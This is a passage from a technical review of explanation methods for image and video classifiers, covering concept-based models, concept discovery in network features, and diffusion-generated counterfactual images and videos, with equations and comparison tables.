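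*READ* (2026), a method for explaining the VideoMamba classifier, also evaluates place and time separately, which shows a difference that a combined score would hide. It identified important moments better than the other methods tested, but was only competitive with an earlier method, MambaLRP, at identifying important places.

### Building the concepts into the classifier

Another way to connect an attribute to a decision is to make the classifier use the attribute. A concept bottleneck model first computes a score for each concept, such as "baseball bat", and then predicts the class from these scores alone. The final step is usually a weighted sum, so each concept's contribution is its score multiplied by its weight for the class. The disadvantage is that this produces a new classifier, whose explanations do not apply to one that is already deployed.

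Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangled Concepts Speak Louder Than Words*, built such a model, called DANCE, which uses movements, objects and scenes as concepts. A language model lists the objects and scenes for each action. Because movements are hard to describe in words, the researchers group short sequences of human poses from the training videos and show each group as a moving stick figure. In a user study, people rated how well a concept matched the movement in clips that activated it. The pose sequences averaged 4.3 out of 5, compared with 3.4 for expert-defined attributes of the UCF101 collection and 2.3 for phrases written by a language model. Phrases like "Body Motion is Vertical Up", which Kanehira and colleagues used, may therefore be hard to interpret even when they are correct.

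The weighted sum can also be used to compare two classes. Subtracting the alternative class's weights from the predicted class's shows how much each concept favoured one over the other. A concept with equal weights contributes nothing, which avoids the problem with "Run". In DANCE, "Basketball Shoot" and "Volleyball Set" share several movements, and the model separates them by subtler movements and the object "Volleyball Poles". The model was 87.5% accurate on UCF101, compared with 88.4% for a version without concepts and 86.8% for a concept model using the expert attributes.

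Users can test an explanation by changing a concept's score. DANCE misclassified a cricket shot as a table tennis shot, mainly because of the scene concept "Table tennis club". When the researchers switched that concept off, the model returned the correct class.

Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) carried out such interventions systematically in *Concepts in Motion*. Their model, MoTIF, divides a video into time windows and scores every concept in each window, so the explanation can show which concepts mattered and when. On Breakfast, a collection of cooking videos, setting the four most influential concepts to zero throughout the video left only 2.8% of predictions unchanged, compared with 90.9% for four random concepts. On HMDB51, a collection of short action clips, the figures were 14.2% and 92.6%.

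Erasing a concept only in its most important windows had a much smaller effect. When Knab and colleagues removed the four most influential combinations of concept and window, 89.1% of the Breakfast predictions stayed the same. They suggest that other windows may contain the same evidence, and that this intervention also changes far fewer scores. A highlighted moment may therefore contribute to the decision without being necessary for it.

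These tests show that the concept scores determine the prediction, but a score may not measure what its name suggests. MoTIF computes the score for "bow" by comparing a window with the word, and an archer's posture or a target might also raise it. *TraCE* (2026) builds concepts from the paths of moving points. It addresses a related problem by measuring how much of a concept's support lies inside boxes around the source of the motion. At least 93% of responses in its user study preferred its explanations to those of DANCE, though preference measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

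How detailed the concepts need to be depends on the task. In *Drop the Details, Get the Gist*, Yoshiyama, Wang and Nakashima (2026) compared three levels of detail on cooking and household videos and found that coarse concepts were sufficient for classification. A list with "Run", "Slow run" and "Fast run" may therefore be more detailed than some classifiers need. But concept models still perform poorly when the exact movement defines the class. In the main comparison on Something-Something V2, MoTIF reached at most 41.9%, while a strong classifier without a concept layer reached 76.8%. Fine-tuning the network that supplies MoTIF's features raised one version's score from 37.3% to 44.8%.

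### Looking for concepts in an existing classifier

When a classifier cannot be replaced, researchers can search its features for recurring patterns without first choosing a vocabulary. In *Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery*, Kowal, Dave and colleagues (2024) group similar neighbouring features within each video into small tubes, then group similar tubes across videos into concepts. Unlike Kanehira and colleagues' tubes, these come from the model's own features and have no attribute labels, so a person has to look at examples of each concept to work out what they have in common.

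A concept's importance is hard to measure in a transformer because masking one concept often has little effect, as other parts of the network may carry the same information. Kowal and colleagues therefore mask many randomly chosen concepts at once and repeat this thousands of times. They score each concept by the average loss in performance over the trials in which it was masked. As a check, they used the same method to rank the attention heads (the parallel units in each attention layer) of an action classifier. Removing the heads ranked least important raised accuracy by 4.3% and reduced computation by 33%.

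A sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each feature vector from a small number of active components, can also find concepts. The components are often easier to interpret than the original features. Dokme and Vishwanath (2026), in *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, found that these components flicker. One that represents a hand pushing an object may be active in frame 3, disappear in frame 4 and return in frame 6. The correlation between consecutive frames was 0.435 for the original features and 0.277 for the components. The components flicker because the autoencoder processes each patch separately, and a small change in the picture can change which 64 components it keeps.

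An additional training term that encourages the same components to stay active from frame to frame reduced the flicker, and together with a grouping of the components it raised the correlation to 0.462. However, the stronger this term is, the less accurately the autoencoder rebuilds the features, so an explanation that follows a smooth path through a video can represent the model less well. Setting the ten most important components to zero lowered action recognition accuracy by 9.3 percentage points, while removing ten random ones had no effect. This accuracy was measured with a simple classifier trained on the components, so the result shows which components are useful for recognising actions, but a separately trained target classifier might rely on others.

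## Generating an edited image that changes the classification

Masking and erasing can only remove evidence, so showing the auklet with a long flat bill requires drawing one. Most recent methods do this with a diffusion model, a generator that turns noise into realistic images, and use the target classifier to steer it towards the alternative class. The edited image therefore depends on both what the classifier responds to and what the generator can draw, and the relative influence of the two varies a great deal between methods.

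### Adding noise and removing it under guidance

Researchers train a diffusion model to remove noise from images. They mix a clean image $x_0$ with noise,

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

where $t$ is the number of the step, $\epsilon$ is random Gaussian noise, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last. A network $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$ with weights $\theta$ learns to estimate the noise in $x_t$. To edit a photograph, a method adds noise up to an intermediate step, which destroys details but keeps the rough layout, and then removes the noise one step at a time.

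Without guidance, this gives a realistic image that resembles the original. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, explain how a classifier can steer it. The estimated noise, multiplied by $-1/\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$, approximates the direction in which noisy images become more probable. By Bayes' rule, the corresponding direction for images of the alternative class $y'$ is the same one plus the gradient of $\log p(y'\mid x_t)$, the classifier's log-probability for that class. In terms of noise, this becomes

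$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)-s\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\nabla_{x_t}\log p(y'\mid x_t)$$

where $s$ sets the strength of the guidance and equals 1 in the derivation. The method uses the corrected noise $\hat\epsilon$ to compute the next, slightly cleaner image:

$$x_{t-1}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\Big(x_t-\frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\hat\epsilon\Big)+\sigma_t z$$

Here $\alpha_t=\bar\alpha_t/\bar\alpha_{t-1}$ describes how much of the image survives a single noising step, $z$ is fresh Gaussian noise, and $\sigma_t$ is its size.

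An invented example with one pixel shows the effect of the minus sign. Let $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ be 0.8 and $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$ be 0.6. A pixel of value 0.5 with noise of 1 becomes 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.0. If the network estimates the noise correctly, solving the mixing formula recovers the clean value, (1.0 − 0.6 × 1) / 0.8 = 0.5. Suppose the alternative class becomes more probable as the pixel gets brighter, with a gradient of 0.5. The corrected noise is then 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, and the clean value rises to (1.0 − 0.6 × 0.7) / 0.8 = 0.725. The edited image is brighter at that pixel because the method treats part of the brightness as signal instead of noise.

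Many methods also add the gradient of a distance from the original photograph, which keeps the edit small.

### Why the gradient often produces invisible changes

Ordinary classifiers learn from clean images, so their gradients on noisy ones are unreliable. A researcher could train a classifier that tolerates noise, but the edits would then explain that classifier instead of the target. DiME, an early diffusion method, finishes the denoising at every step so that the target classifier always receives a clean image. Oueslati and colleagues say this takes around 1,800 denoising steps per edit. Later methods mostly use the one-step estimate from the pixel example, which takes much less computation but gives a poorer image.

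Clean inputs only partly solve the problem. A standard classifier also responds to faint patterns spread over many pixels, so an edit can flip the class without visibly changing the image. In *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, Farid, Schrodi and colleagues (2023) followed the target classifier's gradient in the compressed space of an image autoencoder, without a diffusion model, and got only imperceptible changes. A diffusion model removes much of these patterns because they look like noise, but some can remain. A high flip rate does not rule out the problem, because adversarial examples also flip the class.

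Augustin and colleagues' method, DVCE, brings in a second classifier that its developers trained to resist adversarial examples. The gradients of such robust classifiers tend to produce visible changes. Let $v$ be the target classifier's gradient and $w$ the robust classifier's, both scaled to length 1. If the angle between them exceeds a limit $\varphi$, DVCE replaces them with the direction

$$u=\cos\varphi\;v+\sin\varphi\;w_\perp$$

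where $w_\perp$ is the part of $w$ at right angles to $v$, rescaled to length 1. The robust gradient thus moves to within $\varphi$ of the target's.

Farid and colleagues found that this happens almost all the time. The angle was above 60° in about 98% of the cases they measured. An image of 256 × 256 pixels has 196,608 colour values, and two directions in so large a space are usually close to perpendicular. The researchers also ran DVCE with the robust classifier alone, and the edits looked much like those of the full method. Although $u$ still points mostly along the target's gradient with a limit of 30°, a likely reason for the similarity is that the diffusion model removes most of the target's contribution as noise, while the robust classifier's survives. Whatever the reason, a viewer cannot attribute a DVCE edit to the target classifier alone.

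Farid and colleagues replace the robust classifier with a check against the generator. Their diffusion model works on a compressed version of the image and can estimate the noise with or without a class name or text prompt. The difference between the two estimates gives the direction in which the generator would move the image towards the class. At each position in the compressed image, the method keeps the target classifier's gradient if it is within about 50° of this direction, and sets it to zero otherwise.

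They tested the method on 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, using a ResNet-50 as the target classifier. The table gives the flip rate and the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares a standard network's features on edited and real images. A lower FID means more realistic images.

| Method | Flip rate | FID |
|---|---|---|
| DVCE | 84.0% | 23.9 |
| Latent diffusion without the check | 98.4% | 21.7 |
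| With the check, generator trained on ImageNet | 83.1% | 14.0 |
| With the check, general text-to-image generator | 84.4% | 21.0 |

The check lowers the flip rate by about 15 percentage points with the ImageNet generator. Some of the lost flips were probably adversarial, but others may have relied on real cues that the generator does not associate with the class. Farid and colleagues stress that the generator's class knowledge only filters the gradient, without adding to it, but this filtering can still hide a shortcut. For example, if a classifier recognises horses by a source tag and the generator does not connect tags with the word "horse", the check will remove the gradient that would have added a tag to the image.

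The edits nevertheless led to findings that held up on other photographs. When ResNet-50 misclassified a young bald eagle, the edit that corrected the mistake gave the bird a white head, which young eagles have not yet developed. Farid and colleagues collected 50 other photographs of this kind, and the classifier misclassified 88% of them. It also failed on 74% of painted wooden spoons, which it could take for maracas, and on 48% of closed-toe sandals, which it could take for running shoes. These results are better evidence for the explanations than the look of the edits, because the new photographs did not come from the generator. The edits vary with the random noise, so Farid and colleagues recommend generating several for each photograph.

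### Starting from the classifier's own features

Chowdhury and colleagues first decide where the edited image should lie in the classifier's feature space, and only then draw it. Their method, Mirror-CFE, takes the feature vector $z$ that the classifier's last layer receives. Let $w$ be the alternative class's weights in that layer minus the predicted class's, and $b$ the corresponding difference in biases. The margin $m=w\cdot z+b$ is negative while the predicted class is ahead. The method moves the features straight towards the boundary between the two classes:

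$$z_k=z-2k\,\frac{m}{\|w\|^2}\,w$$

The published formula divides by $\|w\|$ only once, which is correct only if $w$ has length 1. The new margin is $(1-2k)m$, where $m$ is the original margin. If the margin starts at −4, it reaches 0 at $k=0.5$, which is on the boundary, and +4 at $k=1$, which is the starting point reflected across the boundary. A user can watch the picture change as $k$ rises.

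Chowdhury and colleagues train a decoder to turn $z_k$ into an image, leaving the classifier unchanged. The feature vector holds too little detail for large images, so the decoder also receives features from the classifier's earlier layers, and heatmaps for the two classes limit where it can alter those features. The target classifier alone determines the path through feature space, but the decoder, its training images and the heatmaps affect what the viewer sees.

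The decoder can reintroduce adversarial noise. When the researchers trained it only to stay close to the original photograph, it learned to flip the class with invisible changes. They then trained it instead to keep distances between images roughly proportional to distances between feature vectors. On small pictures of clothes, 99% of the edits generated just past the boundary still had the alternative class after blurring, which should destroy adversarial noise. The best earlier methods reached 87 to 88%. But the researchers judged two of their three clothing examples just past the boundary to be adversarial, so a change that survives blurring is not necessarily meaningful. At $k=1$ the changes were visible.

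### Limiting where the edit can fall

Visible changes can still be hard to interpret if there are too many. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations through Region Constraint* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a classifier's prediction changes from jay to bulbul. An earlier method did this by changing the bird's head and feathers, the texture of the branch and the copyright caption, so a viewer cannot tell from the picture which of these changes affected the prediction.

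They therefore choose a region $R$ in advance, a mask with the value 1 where the method can edit and 0 elsewhere. For a query image $x^*$ and a classifier $f$, they look for realistic images $x$ that satisfy

$$\arg\max_{c} f(c\mid x)=y'\quad\text{and}\quad(1-R)\odot x=(1-R)\odot x^*$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The second condition keeps every pixel outside the region the same. The generator is a relative of diffusion models that learned to fill gaps in photographs. Only the region contains noise, so the classifier receives the surroundings intact at every step. The method computes the gradient on the one-step clean estimate, smooths it over successive steps and divides it by the size of the first gradient. It also begins with a partly noised version of the original region, which preserves more of its content. Each of these changes made the edits more realistic in a test on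 about 2,000 images.

The region can come from a heatmap. Sobieski and colleagues add up its pixel scores in small square cells and select the highest-scoring cells until they cover a chosen share of the image. The table compares results for turning zebras into sorrel horses and back, with a ResNet-50 as the target classifier. ACE, an earlier method, creates an adversarial example and passes it through a diffusion model to make the change visible. The last column, COUT, runs from −1 to 1 and is high if copying only a few of the changed pixels into the original moves the classifier towards the alternative class.

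| Method | Flip rate | FID | COUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, better version | 81.0% | 67.7 | −0.25 |
| DVCE | 57.8% | 33.1 | −0.21 |
| Latent diffusion with the generator check | 88.0% | 84.2 | −0.06 |
| Region constraint, 10% of the image | 94.7% | 8.0 | 0.74 |
| Region constraint, 30% of the image | 99.7% | 13.0 | 0.70 |

Small edits get better FID scores because most of each picture is unchanged from the original photograph. A corrected version, sFID, compares the edited images with photographs that the method did not edit. Restricting edits to a region still gives a better sFID, with 16.2 for the smaller region against 43.9 for DVCE.

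Sobieski and colleagues argue that restricting the edit to a region allows causal conclusions. If only the region differs, the change there must have flipped the class, but that does not mean the region was important for the original decision. When they paired irregular masks with photographs at random, edits within masks covering 10 to 20% of the image flipped the class in 88% of the zebra and sorrel photographs and in about 97% of photographs for two pairs of cat classes. The generator can evidently draw enough evidence for the alternative class almost anywhere. In one example, recolouring either the paws or the snout was enough to change the classification from cat to tiger, so neither change was necessary.

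A user can also draw the region by hand or take an object's outline from a segmentation model, which gave flip rates of about 99%. This is useful for testing a specific suspicion. As in the swapping search, though, limiting the edit to the animal's outline would hide any shortcut in the background.

Luu, Le and colleagues (2025), in *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, also take the region from a heatmap, in this case one for the predicted class. They set the gradient to zero outside the region and repeatedly update the compressed image inside it. If $g$ is the full gradient and $M$ the mask, the remaining gradient $M\odot g$ satisfies

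$$g\cdot(M\odot g)=\|M\odot g\|^2\ge 0$$

so the two directions are never more than 90° apart. A small enough step therefore still moves the classifier towards the alternative class, unless the gradient inside the region is zero, but nothing guarantees that it will get there. In a test on 100 images, all edits flipped the class when the region included every pixel with a heatmap score above 0.5. Raising the threshold to 0.7 made the region smaller and the edits sparser, but the flip rate fell to 95%.

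An edit took about 150 seconds. Luu and colleagues give 184 seconds for ACE and 52 for DVCE, but these match the times Farid and colleagues had measured on a different graphics card, so the comparison is only approximate. Their comparison of image quality is also uneven because they ran DVCE on a different classifier. DVCE's FID for zebras and sorrels was 124.9 in their test and 33.1 in Sobieski and colleagues', so figures from different experiments are not directly comparable.

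### Edits that are robust, sparse and different from each other

Bender and colleagues argue that researchers have focused too much on image quality and on keeping changes small. They think exposing a classifier's flaws matters more than making the edit look good. They set three requirements. The classifier must respond strongly to the change, and not just because of a local irregularity in its output (fidelity). Only a few meaningful features should change (understandability). A user should get several different edits if the classifier relies on several features (sufficiency).

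Their method, the smooth counterfactual explorer, has separate mechanisms for fidelity, understandability and sufficiency. For fidelity, the researchers train a second network to imitate the target classifier, using training techniques and activation functions that make its output vary more smoothly. The gradient comes from this second network and passes through a diffusion model, while the target classifier is used to check whether the class has flipped. For understandability, the method restores the original pixels after every step wherever no change is needed. For sufficiency, it blocks the changes it has already used before it searches for another edit.

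Bender and colleagues tested whether the flips were robust by running the edited images through a new network that imitates the target classifier. In the table, the first figure in each cell is the flip rate, and the second is the share of those flips that also occurred with the new network.

| Task | ACE | DiME | Smooth counterfactual explorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling or not | 99.0% / 98.0% | 100.0% / 91.0% | 81.0% / 92.6% |
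| Blond or not | 51.0% / 80.4% | 92.0% / 64.1% | 91.0% / 97.8% |
| Benign or malignant tissue | 56.5% / 29.2% | 93.0% / 44.6% | 53.0% / 100.0% |

Multiplying the two figures gives the share of attempts that end in a confirmed flip. For tissue, this share is 53% for the new method and 41% for DiME, even though DiME's flip rate is much higher. For smiles, it is 97% for ACE and 75% for the new method. The measure probably favours the new method somewhat, because an imitation of the target classifier is used both to guide that method's edits and to check them.

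The new method's clearest improvement is in variety. It scored 73 on the smiling task, compared with 42 for DiME, on a scale where 0 means that two edits change a face's attributes in the same direction. For blond hair, the new method produced one edit that darkened the hair and another that changed features related to gender, which suggests that the classifier relies on both. In a separate test on artificial images, removing the smooth imitation reduced the flip rate from 100% to 2%. Removing the diffusion model reduced the share of flips that the second network confirmed from 96% to 41%.

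### Quality, flip rate and cost in 2026

Newer generators have made edits faster and more realistic, but some reduce the target classifier's role. Oueslati and colleagues' C-VCE builds a layer of named concepts, such as "smiling" and "young", into the diffusion model. The user switches a concept on, and the generator produces the edited image. An external classifier helps determine which parts of the image can change, but not the direction of the edit.

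When C-VCE edited non-smiling celebrity faces to smile, the external classifier labelled 97.9% of them as smiling, compared with 99.8% for a version of DVCE that works on compressed images. C-VCE changed pixels about 31% less on average, and a face detector failed on 2.4% of its edits, compared with 3.8% for the DVCE version. Their realism was similar, with sFIDs of 11.4 for C-VCE and 11.7 for the DVCE version.

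Despite these figures, C-VCE is better suited to showing which attributes go together in the data than to explaining a classifier already in use. When Oueslati and colleagues tried to add beards to women, DVCE flipped the classifier in 75% of cases and C-VCE in 1%. They count this in C-VCE's favour because bearded women are very rare in the training data. But C-VCE will not show a user what the classifier would do with such a face.

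Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues (2026), in *CounterFlow*, instead train a network to transform images of one class directly into images of another. They pair each training image $x_0$ with a similar image $x_1$ of the alternative class. At a random point $x_t=(1-t)x_0+t\,x_1$ between the two, the network $v_\theta$ learns to predict the direction from one to the other:

$$\big\|v_\theta(x_t,t,y_0,y_1)-(x_1-x_0)\big\|^2+\lambda\,t\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x_{t+\delta}),y_1\big)$$

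Here $y_0$ and $y_1$ are the two classes, $x_{t+\delta}$ is the image after a small step in the predicted direction, and the cross-entropy CE is large when the target classifier $f$ does not assign that image to $y_1$. The weight $\lambda$ controls how much this second term counts.

CounterFlow explains a new image by following the learned directions from start to finish, without using gradients from the classifier. Sevellec and colleagues report that it matches or improves on the image quality of the best earlier methods with a fraction of the computation. They illustrate it with handwritten digits and small colour photographs. The target classifier assigns the training images to classes and contributes the second term of the loss. But the first term pulls every edit towards real images of the alternative class, so an edit can include differences that the classifier ignores. Explaining another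 classifier requires retraining the network.

*FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses the target classifier's gradient at every iteration and saves time in other steps. It adds noise to the image once and then keeps the noise level fixed. A generator predicts a clean image in a single step, and the classifier's gradient updates the noisy version. These two steps repeat up to 15 times, stopping as soon as the alternative class reaches a probability of 85%. Masks based on the classifier's gradient limit the edit to parts of the image.

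The amount of noise mixed into the image affects how often edits flip the class and how much they change the image. In a test on smiles, with a mixture of 80% image and 20% noise, only 87.3% of edits flipped the class. With 40% noise, the flip rate was 99.9% and the FID was 2.0. With 80% noise, the flip rate stayed the same, but the FID rose to 12.6 because the edits changed more than necessary.

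FiRe generated 1,000 edits of small face images in 6.4 minutes, about a third of the time needed by MaskDiME, the strongest recent competitor. Its flip rate was 99.9 or 100% on each of the five tasks. Its image quality was slightly to clearly better than MaskDiME's, with an FID of 0.69 against 0.71 for smiles on small images and 17.4 against 22.0 for removing pacemakers from chest X-rays. Because FiRe stops early, its edits shift the classifier's output less than MaskDiME's, with a COUT of 0.57 against 0.87 for smiles on small images.

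FiRe's speed depends on training a generator for each dataset, which took 8.5 to 20.4 hours on four graphics processors. If a suitable generator for MaskDiME already exists, a user who needs 20 hours to train FiRe's would have to make roughly 100,000 edits before FiRe saved any time. FiRe's tests also cover only yes-or-no questions about faces and X-rays. For a classifier with many similar classes, there is better evidence for the region-constrained method, which had flip rates of at least 94.7% on ImageNet when the region came from a heatmap.

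## Generating an edited video that changes the classification

Running an image method separately on every frame of a clip makes the result flicker, because the edits differ slightly from one frame to the next. Some classes also cannot be identified from a single frame. A photograph of a ball halfway up a wall looks the same whether the ball is rising or falling, so an editor that works on one frame at a time has no visible feature to edit that would change the class.

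Wang and colleagues tested this while developing their method, Back To The Feature. They made a synthetic dataset, Shape-Moving, of 64,000 clips in which one object moves up, down, left or right from an arbitrary starting point. The class is the direction of movement, so a classifier needs at least two frames in the right order to identify it. Their target classifier, a video transformer, was 100% accurate. They compared Back To The Feature with three adaptations of the classifier-guided diffusion used for images.

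The table reports structural similarity (SSIM) and Fréchet video distance (FVD) as well as the flip rate. SSIM compares the brightness, contrast and structure of matching frames, and is 1 if they are identical. FVD is the counterpart of FID for whole clips, and lower is better.

| Method | Flip rate | SSIM | FVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance on each frame separately | 28% | 0.90 | 2,072 |
| Guidance on the whole clip, starting half noised | 100% | 0.95 | 1,796 |
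| Guidance on the whole clip, starting from pure noise | 100% | 0.94 | 682 |
| Back To The Feature | 97% | 0.95 | 250 |

Editing frames separately mostly failed to change the class. Starting from a half-noised clip changed it every time, but the results were almost as unrealistic as the clips edited frame by frame. Wang and colleagues explain that a diffusion model determines large structures such as motion while the noise is still strong, and mostly adds texture afterwards. A half-noised clip therefore keeps much of its old movement. Since the class still changed, many of those edits probably changed it through something other than a clean change in the direction of movement.

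### Heart videos generated without steering by the model

The first generated counterfactual videos showed beating hearts. Doctors assess a heart partly by its ejection fraction, the percentage of its blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat. This depends on how much the ventricle shrinks between its fullest and emptiest moments, so measuring it also requires more than one frame.

In *D'ARTAGNAN*, Reynaud, Vlontzos and colleagues (2022) trained a generator that takes an ultrasound clip and a new ejection fraction, and returns a clip of how the same patient's heart might have looked with that ejection fraction. A second network estimates the ejection fraction from a clip. This network is a regressor, so it returns a number instead of a class, but the same kind of explanation applies to it. They froze the regressor, used its error as one of three training losses for the generator,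 and later used it to pick the best of 100 generated versions of each clip. Even the best versions missed the requested value by 15.7 percentage points on average.

Reynaud, Qiao and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Conditioned Cascaded Video Diffusion Models for Precise Echocardiogram Synthesis*, switched to diffusion models, which generate a video from a single frame and the requested ejection fraction. They used the regressor to choose the best of three versions, and the average error fell to 3.8 points for the most accurate model.

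In both systems, the regressor helps choose among finished clips but does not guide their generation. The researchers wanted to show how a patient's scan would look with a different ejection fraction, and to produce training data for rare cases. Both aims concern hearts rather than the regressor. If the regressor had relied on a marking at the edge of the scan, the diffusion models would still have drawn a weaker heartbeat, because weaker heartbeats accompany low ejection fractions in the data.

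### LD-ViCE: steering every denoising step

*LD-ViCE* (Varshney, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) incorporates the model it aims to explain into the denoising. Its generator is CogVideoX, a diffusion model that produces videos from text. An encoder first compresses the clip into a smaller grid of numbers covering space and time, and the method then adds noise to this grid.

As with images, each denoising step $t$ yields a slightly less noisy grid, $\tilde z_{t-1}$, and a one-step guess at the clean one, $v_t$. The decoder $D$ turns $v_t$ into a clip, and the target model $f$ processes it. The loss $\mathcal L$ measures how far the output is from the requested class or value $y'$, and its gradient corrects the grid:

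$$z_{t-1}=\tilde z_{t-1}-\sqrt{\frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_t}}\;\lambda_c\,\nabla_{v_t}\mathcal L\big(f(D(v_t)),\,y'\big)$$

Here $\lambda_c$ sets the strength of the guidance, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is the share of the original signal left at step $t$, as for images. The square root is 1 when $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.5 and 0.33 when it is 0.9, so the same gradient changes the clip more when the clip is noisier. In the main experiments, the method takes 15 such steps and then decodes the result. Varshney and colleagues call the target model a black box because they do not change its weights, but the method needs its gradients.

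The encoder and the generator also alter details that have nothing to do with the target model. To find them, LD-ViCE denoises the same noisy grid a second time without guidance, which gives a reference clip $x_{\text{den}}$. It then compares this with the guided clip $x_{\text{cf}}$ at every pixel of every frame, adding up the differences over the three colour channels $k$:

$$M=\mathbb 1\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{3}\big|x_{\text{cf},k}-x_{\text{den},k}\big|>t_{\text{sup}}\Big],\qquad x_{\text{final}}=(1-M)\odot x+M\odot x_{\text{cf}}$$

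The mask $M$ is 1 where guidance made a difference larger than the threshold $t_{\text{sup}}$. The final clip takes the edited pixel where $M$ is 1 and the pixel from the original clip $x$ everywhere else.

Suppose a grey pixel has the value 0.55 in the original, 0.502 in the guided clip and 0.500 in the unguided one. Both runs changed the pixel noticeably, but they differ from each other by only 3 × 0.002 = 0.006. With a threshold of 0.02, the method attributes the change to the generator and restores 0.55. If the guided value had been 0.60, the difference would have been 0.30 and the method would have kept the edit.

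### Results on hearts and faces

For the heart test, Varshney and colleagues used 1,288 ultrasound clips and a regressor like the one from 2023. If the regressor estimated an ejection fraction of at least 50%, which counts as normal, they asked for an edit that would lower it to 35%. Otherwise, they asked for an edit to 60%. For the face test, they used 7,847 clips and a classifier of seven emotions, and picked the alternative emotion at random.

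They measured success on the heart clips by the average error and by $R^2$:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i (y'_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y'_i-\bar y)^2}$$

where $y'_i$ is the requested value, $\hat y_i$ the regressor's estimate for the edited clip and $\bar y$ the mean of the requested values. It is 1 if every edit hits its target.

| Version | Hearts: $R^2$ | Hearts: average error | Hearts: SSIM | Faces: flip rate | Faces: SSIM |
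|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the mask | 1.00 | 0.29 points | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| With the mask | 0.86 | 3.07 points | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.95 |

An error of 0.29 points means that the regressor's output almost exactly matched the researchers' target. The clip may still not show a heart with an ejection fraction of 35%, because the regressor can be wrong about real hearts too. Varshney and colleagues say that experts need to check whether such clips are clinically plausible.

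$R^2$ is a misleading way to compare LD-ViCE with the earlier generators. The best 2023 model has a higher $R^2$ than the masked version of LD-ViCE (0.93 against 0.86) but also a larger root mean square error (5.3 points against 4.1). An error of a given size lowers $R^2$ more when the targets are close together, and LD-ViCE has only two targets, 35 and 60, while the 2023 targets ranged from 15 to 85. The errors are not fully comparable either, because the 2023 models often had to make larger changes but could use the best of three attempts.

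The edits to faces look sensible. Edits towards anger furrow the brows and tighten the lips, and edits towards sadness redden the eyes and nose and lower the corners of the mouth. Without the mask, the edits also faintly change other parts of the picture, such as a microphone.

### What the mask removes

The mask makes the clips look better, but it also cancels about a fifth of the flips on faces. It discards changes the guidance made that fall below the threshold, and it restores fine detail that the encoder had smoothed away. Either effect could undo a flip. The target model can be sensitive to such detail. Varshney and colleagues found that the heart regressor became less accurate on clips they had compressed and decompressed but not edited.

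In either case, the visible change alone was not enough to flip the classification of those clips. A viewer of the unmasked version would think the furrowed brows caused the flip, when it also needed changes too faint to notice. The masked clips that still flip are therefore better explanations, and users should run the classifier again after masking to identify them.

Raising the threshold lowers the flip rate. On faces, the rate falls from 1.00 at a threshold of 0.01 to 0.96 at 0.05 and 0.79 at 0.10, the threshold Varshney and colleagues chose. At 0.05 the SSIM is 0.91, but the FVD is 44.7, worse than the 28.1 without a mask and the 19.8 at 0.10, possibly because mixing many original and edited pixels creates a patchwork that looks less natural than either clip alone. On hearts, raising the threshold from 0.01 to 0.04 lowered $R^2$ from 0.95 to 0.57.

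A clean difference map can also mislead. If the classifier had responded to the microphone, but only through small changes in pixel values, the mask would have removed those changes and left only the changes to the face.

### The text prompt

By default, LD-ViCE also gives the generator a text prompt that names the alternative class, for example by describing a social setting with a happy expression. The prompt could undermine the explanation, because the generator could draw a smile even if the classifier doesn't use the mouth.

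Varshney and colleagues repeated the experiments with an empty prompt. On faces, the flip rate stayed at 1.00, SSIM stayed at 0.83, and FVD rose only from 28.1 to 29.3. The heart results hardly changed either. Guidance from the target model is evidently enough to reach the requested output. Leaving out the prompt barely affects these averages, although the edits themselves may have differed, so an empty prompt is the better choice for explaining the classifier.

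### Actions that the edit does not show

LD-ViCE was less convincing on Something-Something V2, a collection of videos of hand movements with objects. Varshney and colleagues looked at selected examples and gave no flip rate. When they asked for a change from bending something to bending it until it breaks, the edits altered the right region, but the object did not reliably break. When they asked for a change from pouring to pouring until the container overflows, the container looked fuller but nothing spilled. The classifier still often assigned these clips to the alternative class with high confidence.

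Varshney and colleagues suspect that the background or biases in the data triggered the classifier. If so, the edit has exposed a real weakness, because the classifier can report an overflow in a video that doesn't show one. But an adversarial example would produce the same result. To find out which explanation is right, one could film nearly full containers that do not overflow and check how the classifier labels them.

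### Back To The Feature: searching for another continuation

Wang and colleagues (CVPR 2026) generate a new video instead of editing a noised copy of the clip. They use Wan-I2V, a diffusion model that takes a picture as the first frame and generates the rest. With a fixed first frame and a sampler that adds no further randomness, the video depends only on the starting noise. Each noise pattern gives a different continuation of the same first frame, and the method searches for one that the target classifier assigns to the alternative class.

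The search has two stages. In the first, called inversion, the method looks for noise that reproduces the original clip. It starts from random noise $z_T$, generates a compressed clip $\hat z_0$ in a single denoising step, and adjusts the noise to reduce $\|\hat z_0-z_i\|_1$, the total difference from the compressed original $z_i$. The search for the alternative class then starts close to the original clip.

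In the second stage, the method decodes the generated clip $\hat x$, runs the target classifier and adjusts the starting noise again, this time to minimise

$$-\log p_{c'}(\hat x)+\lambda\,\frac{1}{9N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big\|G(\hat x_n)-G(x_n)\big\|_F^2$$

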